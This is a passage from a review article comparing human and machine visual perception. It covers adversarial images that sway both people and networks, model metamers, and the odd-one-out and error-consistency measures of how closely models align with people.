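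How the researchers chose the questions also affects the comparison. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, at least three out of four human raters also had to get it right. The exam therefore concentrates on questions that are harder for models than for people, and its scores are a poor measure of how often a model errs on ordinary photographs. The exam also doesn't involve searching for the smallest change that would fool each model, as the work on adversarial examples does, so a model with a high score could still be fooled by altered images.

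The exam does show that recent models still make errors on pictures that most people find easy, even when those models rarely fail overall. This fits the results on shape bias, where newer vision-language models were closer to people than earlier models were, but still didn't match them. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text, which hints at the cause. If a model's internal values for a picture don't record which mug has steam above it, further reasoning can't recover that information, whereas a person who is unsure can look at the mug again.

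## What people see in images made to fool machines

Researchers have often assumed that adversarial examples don't affect people, or have checked only by looking at the images, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their stickers. Tests on observers by several groups since 2018 have shown that people are not completely immune.

### Cats and dogs in 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, guessed that a perturbation that fools many networks might also fool people. They computed each perturbation using ten convolutional networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, because the eye sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale. The changes were easy to notice, but people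 with enough time generally still saw the original object.

Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of noise masks, and pressed one of two buttons to label it. Each session used one pair of labels: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some photographs were unaltered, some had a perturbation towards the other label, and some had that kind of perturbation turned upside down. Turning it upside down adds just as much noise, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time.

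People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.66 (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation). The effect didn't appear in everyone. Counting each person once for every pair of labels they were tested on, accuracy was lower with the perturbation the right way up in 61 of 91 cases.

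A perturbation that lines up with the picture might simply hide the parts that people need, such as the outline of an ear. Veerabadran and colleagues take this possibility seriously because, even with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, 50 other people were wrong 13.5% of the time with the perturbation the right way up and 8.9% of the time with it upside down.

Elsayed and colleagues ran a second test that mostly avoids this problem. They perturbed a photograph of, for example, an aeroplane towards "dog" and let people answer only "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't systematically make it look more like a dog than a cat. People still chose the target label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, most often for the spider and snake pair. The bias was statistically significant only among faster answers.

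The group used brief flashes partly to limit feedback in the brain. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) examined the related idea that people and networks might find the same images difficult if people had less time. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*. A short flash may therefore make people less accurate without making them much more like a network.

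### Patterns that look like nonsense

Some images that fool networks don't start from a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved patterns that AlexNet labelled with high confidence. Their program did this without anyone looking at the patterns. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, it kept the pattern that had drawn the highest confidence so far. At each step it picked one of these patterns, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. The new pattern replaced the old one for any label in which the network was now more confident.

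The researchers made patterns in two ways. In the first, the program altered each pixel separately, which produced something like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across all labels was only 21.59%, but confidence had reached at least 99% for 45 labels. In the second, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. The median confidence for these patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Networks trained on handwritten digits were even easier to fool, and both methods soon produced patterns that these networks classified with 99.99% confidence.

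Nguyen and colleagues described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but noticed that many shared features with the object named by their label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. They reasoned that, to be labeled a baseball, a pattern needs only the features that distinguish a baseball from the other labels. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered confidence slightly, so the extra copies had counted as evidence. This fits the finding that networks such as VGG-16 roughly add up evidence from small patches.

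### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total to test whether people could work out how a network had labelled such images. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the label. Besides the nonsense patterns, they used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects whose surface texture made a network mislabel them from several angles.

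In experiment 3b in the table, researchers asked people "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. The results were about the same as when people had to guess the machine's label, so the agreement didn't depend on asking them to imagine how a machine would respond.

The table's third and fourth columns show Zhou and Firestone's measure. The fifth shows the measure Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used when they reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* All figures are percentages.

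| Experiment and images | Options | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: regular patterns | network's label or a random one | 98 | 94 | 74.2 | 50 |
| 2: regular patterns | network's first or second choice | 91 | 71 | 61.6 | 50 |
| 3a: regular patterns | 48 labels | 88 | 79 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| 3b: regular patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90 | 81 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
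| 4: static | 8 images for one label | 81 | 100 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| 5: altered digits | 9 other digits | 89 | 73 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| 6: photographs with a noise patch | network's label or a random one | 87 | 100 | 73.5 | 50 |
| 7: textured objects | network's label or a random one | 83 | 78 | 59.6 | 50 |

### Ninety per cent or ten per cent

The two groups disagree mainly about which column to read. Their measures are:

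people above chance = people who match the network more often than guessing would / all people

average agreement = average over people of (images on which the person matches the network / all images)

In the experiments with 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses matches the network once on average. Anyone with two or more matches therefore counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one match. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would have counted as above chance. The actual figures were 88% and 90%, so people did get information from the patterns. But none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on half the images.

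Dujmović and colleagues argue that the average shows how weak the agreement was. Agreement also varied between patterns. One pattern looked like a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48. For about three quarters of the patterns, the label people chose most often wasn't the network's.

The journal eLife published its reviewers' comments with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. One reviewer, evidently Firestone, replied that Zhou and Firestone had wanted only to test the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable. The reviewer compared this to a diet, which can't be totally ineffective if 95% of people on it lose some weight, even if most of them lose very little. The reviewer also quoted Nguyen as agreeing that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

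Both measures are valid, and people did better than guessing on both in all eight experiments. The share of people above chance is good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same features, but it is weak evidence of how many they share. The average is a better guide to that, and an average of 10% with 48 options is far below the 99% confidence a network gives its label.

Forced choices also hide how unsure people are. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its tests on people, because a lucky guess would otherwise look the same as real recognition. None of Zhou and Firestone's experiments gave people this option, and the networks didn't have it either.

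### Volcano, lighter, missile or table lamp

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own. In the first, 200 people chose among four labels for each of ten regular patterns. Half of the people saw three wrong labels picked at random, while the other half saw wrong labels picked because they shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, the similar labels for a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement with AlexNet was 49.8% with the random labels and 28.5% with the similar ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

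People seem to have ruled out labels that clearly didn't fit and guessed among the rest, whereas the network had chosen "volcano" from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. But the researchers had picked the similar labels because they seemed to fit, so it isn't surprising that other people found them tempting too.

The second experiment compared different patterns for the same label. A separate group of 100 people had picked the patterns that looked most and least like each label, such as a penguin. Agreement with the network was far above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst, although the network had labelled both with the same confidence. Some of this difference was bound to appear, because people had chosen the patterns by resemblance. Still, it shows that a pattern's effect on the network is a poor guide to how it looks to people.

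In the third experiment, people chose among ten labels, so guessing would match the network's label 10% of the time. Average agreement with the network was 26% for patterns evolved on ImageNet networks and close to chance for those evolved on digit networks. For digit patterns made of static, agreement was no better than chance.

The fourth experiment by Dujmović and colleagues gives the strongest evidence of a difference. They computed new static images from a network's weights instead of breeding them, then showed people three at a time and asked which contained, for example, a robin. People's choices matched the network's labels only at chance, both for images computed on AlexNet and for those computed on ResNet-18, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. It had been above chance for all eight of Zhou and Firestone's static images, so agreement depends heavily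 on how the static is made.

An image that fools one network may not fool another, so people don't necessarily differ from networks just because an image doesn't fool them. The fifth experiment therefore used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the person's choices included wrong labels for similar-looking objects. People agreed more with each other than with the networks. These networks evidently shared something that people lacked, though the tempting wrong labels again lowered the agreement between people and networks.

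*SCOOTER* (2025) reports a similar separation using a different measure. It found little relation between how many of four other models an altered image fooled and how well the alteration escaped people's notice.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Zhou and Firestone had mostly used changes that people can see. They doubted that anyone could find the target in a photograph with faint changes to every pixel, even in a forced choice. Veerabadran and colleagues tested such changes, limiting them to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps per colour value, and let people take as long as they liked.

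People saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The researchers computed the perturbations using six networks. They also averaged over random rotations, sizes and shifts, because people would sit at different distances from different screens. Eykholt and colleagues had averaged in a similar way for the stickers.

The table shows three versions of the experiment. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the picture that the networks favoured, averaged over all four sizes. Guessing would give 50%.

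| The two pictures | People | Favoured picture chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cat, perturbed to be more or less like a cat | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", and the same with the perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. At 2 steps, the smallest size, it was small but statistically reliable in all three versions, with effect sizes of 0.18 to 0.20. In the cat-or-truck version, people chose the favoured picture on 52% of trials at that size. The average over all four sizes was about 56%, so the three larger sizes must have averaged about 57%. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, gives a similar figure for the smallest size, a bias of 2 to 3 points, in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*.

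In the first version of the experiment, people could have been choosing the less damaged picture, because a perturbation may make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the image. The mirrored perturbation controls for the amount of noise, but imperfectly, because the pictures with the unmirrored perturbation looked more distorted. A further test showed that people weren't choosing by distortion.

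The cat-or-truck version is the most convincing. The researchers showed the same two pictures each time and changed only the question. People tended to choose one picture when asked about cats and the other when asked about trucks. If they had just preferred the cleaner or the noisier picture, they would have chosen the same one both times.

The perturbations probably affected people partly through edges. In another experiment, 396 people compared pictures altered using convolutional networks with pictures altered using vision transformers, and clearly preferred the transformers' pictures as examples of the target (effect size 0.91). The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people chose the transformers' pictures more often when their edges were stronger relative to those in the other picture. The correlation was only 0.16, so edges explain at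 most a small part of the preference.

### A small bias and a wrong answer

A 52% result doesn't mean that 2% of people saw a cat in an omelette. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked what was in them, people made few errors even at 16 steps.

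The softmax formula helps explain how a change can affect one kind of answer and not the other. Suppose a person's impression of an omelette corresponds to scores of 6.00 for "omelette" and −2.00 for "cat", and a perturbation raises the "cat" score to −1.92.

- If the question is which picture looks more like a cat, only the two "cat" scores matter. They differ by 0.08, so the person chooses the altered picture 52% of the time.
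- If the question is what the picture shows, "omelette" still leads by 7.92, and the confidence in "cat" is about 0.0004.

The perturbation would have to close a gap of 8 points to make the person call the image a cat. A successful attack does roughly this to a network.

Veerabadran and colleagues also gave the side-by-side test to a network they hadn't used to compute the perturbations. At 2 steps, it chose the favoured picture 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. On the softmax scale, these figures correspond to differences of 1.76 for the network and 0.08 for people, a ratio of about 22. People's choices may not follow softmax exactly, and inattentive answers pull their figure towards 50%, but neither is likely to account for most of the gap.

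Zhou and Firestone also point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express that distinction, so "this looks like a dog" and "this is a dog" lead to the same output. Some of the networks' strange answers may therefore come from having to choose a label from the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list usually includes the correct label for a perturbed photograph, and the network still gives a different one.

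### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The effects on people were much larger when the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained versions. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask, then chose among nine animal categories.

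Gaziv and colleagues kept most of their perturbations at or below 30, using the same measure of size as Ilyas and colleagues. A perturbation of 30, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each color value by about 20 brightness steps. Two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

Perturbations of size 30 from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations of the same size from the best adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing.

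Random noise can't explain this effect. In the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people's error rate was 13.4% with random changes of the same size, compared with 11.6% for clean pictures. Mixing in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, didn't make people report that animal either. The effect also didn't depend on haste, since it persisted at 800 milliseconds in a test with perturbations of size 20.

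The biggest difference from the earlier studies was the network. An adversarially trained network relies less on non-robust features, so a perturbation has to change more robust ones, which people are more likely to use too. The size of the perturbations doesn't explain the different results. Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations as large as 49 on the same measure, and these raised the error rate by only a few points.

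Misleading people took surprisingly little change to the pictures, only about twice as much perturbation as it took to mislead a second adversarially trained network equally often. One could still object that these pictures don't fool people. If a perturbation paints enough of a fish over a dog, "fish" is a reasonable answer, and by the usual definition a picture that no longer looks like a dog isn't an adversarial example. Elsayed and colleagues had counted an answer as an error because people with unlimited time still saw the original object, but Gaziv and colleagues can't rely on that argument to the same extent.

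This is also a problem for robustness tests. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some perturbations of at most 8 brightness steps changed what the picture seemed to show, at least to the researchers. Standard tests count every such case as a model failure, but if people would give the same new answer, the model has arguably done nothing wrong.

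### Newer tests of robust networks

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) suggests that adversarially trained networks do not see much as people do. It compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each picture. The classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing, while the majority answer of the other people predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Another 17 models did better, agreeing with people 67.3% of the time on average, but pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same images.

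These were presumably difficult pictures, since good classifiers agree with people on most ordinary photographs. The result is compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues, who searched for changes that strongly affected a robust network and found that they strongly affected people too. A network can be useful for finding changes that alter people's answers and still be bad at predicting their answers to pictures made in other ways. The networks also differed, since Gaziv and colleagues used versions of ResNet-50, which wasn't among the four classifiers in the newer study.

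Other follow-ups use networks to find where people's perception is unstable. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images made to lie between two labels for a network, such as frog and turtle. People took longer over the images on which their answers varied more. The researchers then adjusted the networks to individual people and made images to steer each person's answer. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues take a similar approach, using altered images to try to change the activity of chosen neurons without affecting their neighbours.

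### Kind or degree

Perturbed photographs shift the responses of people and ordinary networks in the same direction, and the difference is mostly that networks respond much more strongly. The perturbations make a network give a wrong label with high confidence, while their effect on people shows up only when people are forced to choose between labels over many trials. With adversarially trained networks, the gap in sensitivity can shrink to a factor of about two.

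The computed static is the best candidate for a difference in kind between human and machine vision, since people found nothing in it. But that experiment was designed to detect clear agreement, so it could easily have missed a bias of two points, like the one Veerabadran and colleagues found with hundreds of people. Firestone's side also argues that people's eyes may be unable to resolve such fine noise. Dujmović and colleagues answer that acuity can't be the main reason people and networks differ, because networks also make strange errors when an object changes only in colour or pose, which anyone can see.

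It would be useful to test people on Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network and almost no others. If the perturbations reflect only that network's quirks, people should show no bias towards the target label, even in the side-by-side test with large samples. That result would indicate a difference in kind between the network and people, but the same difference would exist between the network and other networks.

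### The same question for road signs

These experiments used animals, objects, digits and abstract patterns, so they aren't direct evidence of how people respond to an altered stop sign. Zhou and Firestone mention a speed-limit sign only as a hypothetical example. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) reports a more relevant study, in which 32 people rated the realism of altered traffic signs from 1 to 5, with unlimited viewing time. The ratings measure whether an alteration looks natural, which matters if an attacker wants nobody to remove it, but not whether it changes what people read.

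The cat-or-truck method would work well for signs. Researchers could put computed stickers on two stop signs so that a network classifies one as "Speed Limit 45" and the other as "yield", then ask people which looks more like a speed limit sign and which looks more like a yield sign. A third stop sign, with the speed-limit stickers turned upside down, would help show whether the stickers' arrangement matters. Everyone would presumably still recognize all three as stop signs.

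People could also try to guess the classifier's answer from its list of labels. Someone who knows the answer is one of 16 other road signs might notice that black marks on white look more like a speed-limit sign than like most of the others, and so pick that sign more often than chance.

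## Comparing the two representations directly

A wrong label shows that a network and a person differ on one image, but it is little evidence of how each represents the object. Two observers can give the same label for different reasons. Researchers have therefore also compared the representations themselves. They can read a network's internal values directly, but usually have to infer a person's representation from behaviour.

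### Images that only a network treats as the same

Any system that recognises objects has to treat some different images as equivalent. In colour vision, two physically different mixtures of light can look identical because they cause the same response in the eye. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made similar pairs for networks. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same internal values in a network as a natural image does. If a network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers.

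To make one, the researchers choose a photograph and a layer of the network, then start from an image of random noise. A program adjusts the pixels in small steps, much as it would to compute a perturbation, until the layer's values nearly match those the photograph produces.

Suppose a layer computed only the sum of two pixel values. For a photograph with pixels of 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 1.0. If the noise starts at 0.9 and 0.3, the program lowers both by 0.1 and stops at 0.8 and 0.2, because the sum is now 1.0. The finished image matches the photograph in what the layer computes but can differ in every other way.

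Each layer of these networks computes its values only from those of earlier layers, so a metamer that matches the photograph at the chosen layer also matches it at all later layers and gets the same label. Feather and colleagues checked that every metamer got the same label as its photograph, and that the values matched far better than those of two randomly chosen photographs.

They made metamers for ten networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. About twenty people viewed each set of images, with a noise mask after every image, and assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers for the last layers followed no detectable pattern,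 so those metamers didn't consistently resemble some other object.

With a metamer, the network fails to respond to the difference between two images that look completely different to people. This is the opposite of the fault behind adversarial examples, where a network responds to a difference that people ignore. A network could have one fault without the other. If it labelled every picture of a dog "dog", no matter how the picture was perturbed, no adversarial example could make it miss a dog, but it might still label many noise patterns "dog".

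The nonsense patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved have a similar fault, but they only had to produce high confidence in one label. A metamer has to reproduce the values of a whole layer, which is much harder.

Feather and colleagues asked people to recognise the metamers, not to say whether they looked identical to the photographs. This is a fairer test of the networks. A network trained to name objects doesn't need to keep the details that show which particular dog is in the picture, even though people can see them, but it should keep some of the information that lets people recognise a dog.

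### Quirks of single networks

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise those from late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than required by the task.

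People might have such quirks too. An image that is a metamer of a cat for one person could look like noise to everybody else. Researchers can't compute such images, because they would need access to the brain's internal values. Feather and colleagues think human quirks are unlikely to explain the result, because some changes to a network's design or training greatly reduced its quirks. That shows recognition systems can have fewer quirks, but it is only indirect evidence about people. *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

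Networks also have much in common with each other and with brains. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that they learn many of the same dimensions, or directions of variation between images. These shared dimensions also matched human brain scans best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. The two studies are compatible if networks share a core that processes natural images much as people do, and also have quirks that appear mainly on artificial images.

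Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Other networks also recognised these metamers more often, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the peculiarities of individual networks. But people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than ordinary photographs. Choosing from a list of 16 categories also makes even badly distorted images seem more recognisable than they are.

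More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted perturbations about equally well. One smoothed its values before each reduction in resolution to prevent false patterns, and the other started with filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much better, though mostly those from its middle layers.

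Two other suspected causes had little effect. Networks trained without labels produced late-layer metamers about as unrecognisable as those of ordinary classifiers. Networks trained on repainted photographs did too, which means texture bias can't be the main cause. The late-layer metamers of networks that recognise spoken words were also unrecognisable and sounded like noise.

### The odd one out

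People can also compare objects without naming them. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that is least like the other two. For a network, researchers compute the similarity of each pair from its internal values and take the picture outside the most similar pair as its choice:

similarity = sum over dimensions of (value for one object × value for the other)

In this made-up example, the objects are a lizard, a dog and a lettuce, and there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "green".

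| | Lizard (animal, green) | Dog (animal, green) | Lettuce (animal, green) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0 | 0, 1.5 |
| Network | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1.5 |

For the person, the similarity of lizard and dog is 1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.25. The next table gives all the similarities. The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of choosing each pair as the most similar, calculated with softmax.

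| | Lizard and dog | Lizard and lettuce | Dog and lettuce | Odd one out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 2.25 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.17) | 0 (0.08) | Lettuce |
| Network | 0.25 (0.11) | 2.25 (0.81) | 0 (0.08) | Dog |

The person and the network use the same dimensions, but the network represents the lizard mainly as green and gives less weight to its being an animal.

With real observers, the dimensions are unknown. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, inferred them from the choices. They used 4.7 million human choices among pictures of 1,854 objects, and 20 million choices computed from a late layer of VGG-16 for a larger set of pictures of the same objects. A program then searched for a short list of values for each object that would predict the choices. It allowed no negative values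 and favoured lists with many zeros, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. It found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Raters sorted the dimensions into visual ones, such as "round" or "green", conceptual ones, such as "related to food", and mixtures of the two, without knowing which came from people. Conceptual dimensions dominated in people, while VGG-16 and four other networks had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. CLIP still leaned towards visual properties, but less strongly, perhaps because it learned from images together with text.

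The two sets of representations were moderately similar overall, with a correlation of 0.55. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in detail. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension for animals, but the network's had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so this may be a milder version of the shortcuts networks learn from backgrounds.

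Mahner and colleagues had also examined the network's dimensions without reference to people, using heat maps and computer-generated images. In those tests the dimensions seemed to match their labels. The researchers found the mismatches only when they looked for objects that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. A label such as "animal" can therefore make a network's representation look more human than it is.

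However, judging similarity is a different task from recognising objects. Someone who groups a lizard with a dog is using knowledge about animals that they may not need to recognise the lizard. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people, when recognising objects quickly, rely on visual properties as heavily as the networks do.

### Retraining models on human judgements

In the lizard example, the network already has the information it needs to choose the lettuce. Tripling its "animal" values and dividing its "green" values by three would lead it to that choice. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) began with this kind of adjustment in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They learned a linear transformation of a large pretrained vision model's values that made its odd-one-out choices resemble people's, including how divided people were over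 each triplet. A penalty kept the transformation from disrupting similarities between closely related images.

The adjusted model agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets, close to the best achievable score of about 66.7%, which is limited by people's disagreement with each other. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used this model as a teacher, instead of human judges, for ten million more triplets. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and made each triplet from two photographs in one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible pair, and the researchers retrained other models to give similar probabilities.

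To test the retrained models, the group collected new human judgements on three kinds of triplet: those with objects from broadly different categories, those with all three objects from the same category, and those with two objects from one category and the third from another. The table shows the percentage of each model's choices that matched the majority of people, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Guessing would give 33.3%.

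| Triplets | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The first row changed most. One ordinary classifier had been barely better than guessing at picking the odd one out of three very different things. ImageNet training rewards a network for telling a terrier from a spaniel, but not for treating both as closer to a fish than to a teapot. The researchers compared the models with the majority choice, and individual people often depart from the majority, so scores above the human figure don't mean that the models understand the categories better than people do.

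The retrained models also tended to be unsure about the same triplets as people. For broadly different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards.

Retraining helped with other tasks too. When the models learned new classes from one labelled photograph per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. Before retraining, a vision transformer represented lizards much like some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, its representations of lizards were closer to those of other animals. This plausibly explains some of the gains, because a model given one lizard as an example of "animal" is less likely to label a cucumber as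 an animal too.

ImageNet-A contains no computed perturbations, so the improvement on it doesn't show that the retrained models would resist an attack like the one on the stop sign. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions, and that a technical system shouldn't always copy those judgements.

### Failing on the same images

A model can judge similarity as people do and still fail on different images. Counting how often a person and a model are both right is a poor test of this, because two accurate observers will agree on most images anyway. Error consistency measures whether two observers succeed and fail on the same images more often than their accuracies predict:

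κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Suppose two people and a network each classify 80 of 100 distorted photographs correctly. The expected agreement for any pair of them is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

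| Pair | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| One person and the network | 66 | 28 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.125 |

Two such observers would share four errors by chance. The two people share ten, while the person and the network share six, even though all three are equally accurate. κ is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 when they share no more errors than chance predicts. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of only about 0.39 between people on a standard set of altered images.

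The measure works badly on easy images. If two observers each make one error in 100, κ is 1 if they fail on the same image and about −0.01 if they don't, so a single image determines the score. Researchers therefore use distorted images, but if the distortion is so strong that everyone is guessing, the errors have no shared pattern.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with this by sorting distortions according to how much they lowered people's accuracy. A blur filter's setting is a poor guide to difficulty, and it has no equivalent for a change in contrast. They compared 31 models with people on moderately and severely difficult images, leaving out conditions in which people did no better than chance. Besides error consistency, they measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong label, again corrected for chance.

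On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks and vision-language models resembled people more closely than vision transformers did. On severely difficult images, vision transformers resembled people about as closely as vision-language models did, and convolutional networks were the least similar. Averaging over all difficulties would have hidden this reversal. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

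The vision transformers were usually more accurate than the convolutional networks on undistorted images, so their poor result on moderately difficult ones wasn't due to generally weak image recognition. They misclassified different images than people did. The vision-language models did best overall, but they had learned both from text and from different, often much larger, collections of images than most of the other models, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

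### Who gets mistaken for whom

Error consistency also ignores the direction of mistakes. If an observer calls 20% of cats "dog" but only 5% of dogs "cat", the two rates differ by 0.15. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, computed such differences for all 120 pairs of categories in the brief-flash trials that Geirhos and colleagues had collected in 2018. They summarised them with two numbers:

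breadth = pairs with any difference / all pairs

strength = average difference among those pairs

| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had slight one-way tendencies in many pairs, while networks had strong ones in fewer pairs. The network that called almost every noisy picture a bottle is an extreme example. Most networks didn't have a single wrong label that was always the most common, however. The most common wrong label changed with the type of distortion, more so for networks than for people.

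Training on distorted images reduced the strength of the networks' one-way errors to below the human level, and the breadth of those errors remained well below it. These networks did not differ significantly from people on a single overall score for one-way errors, so that score alone would have made them look more human-like than they were.

The breadth result is less certain than the strength result. Breadth counts a pair even if the difference is tiny, so it rises with the number of answers and probably with the variety of people who gave them. Caglar and colleagues found lower breadth for individuals than for people combined, and attribute this to the smaller number of trials. The difference in strength held even for individuals, whose average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, compared with at least 0.121 for the standard convolutional networks.

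In 15 newer models, including vision transformers, the errors were also concentrated in fewer pairs and more lopsided than people's. Models that rank among the most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP, had a breadth of 0.495 with all strengths of each distortion combined, compared with 0.923 for people. A model can therefore fail on many of the same images as people but make different kinds of mistakes on them.

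### Learning labels and learning images

What a model learns to do may affect how human-like it becomes. An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is for a given image. A generative model learns how probable the image itself is, which requires it to represent more than the differences between labels. Earlier comparisons of the two usually also differed in the design, size or training data of the models. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept these fixed and used one kind of network that can learn both:

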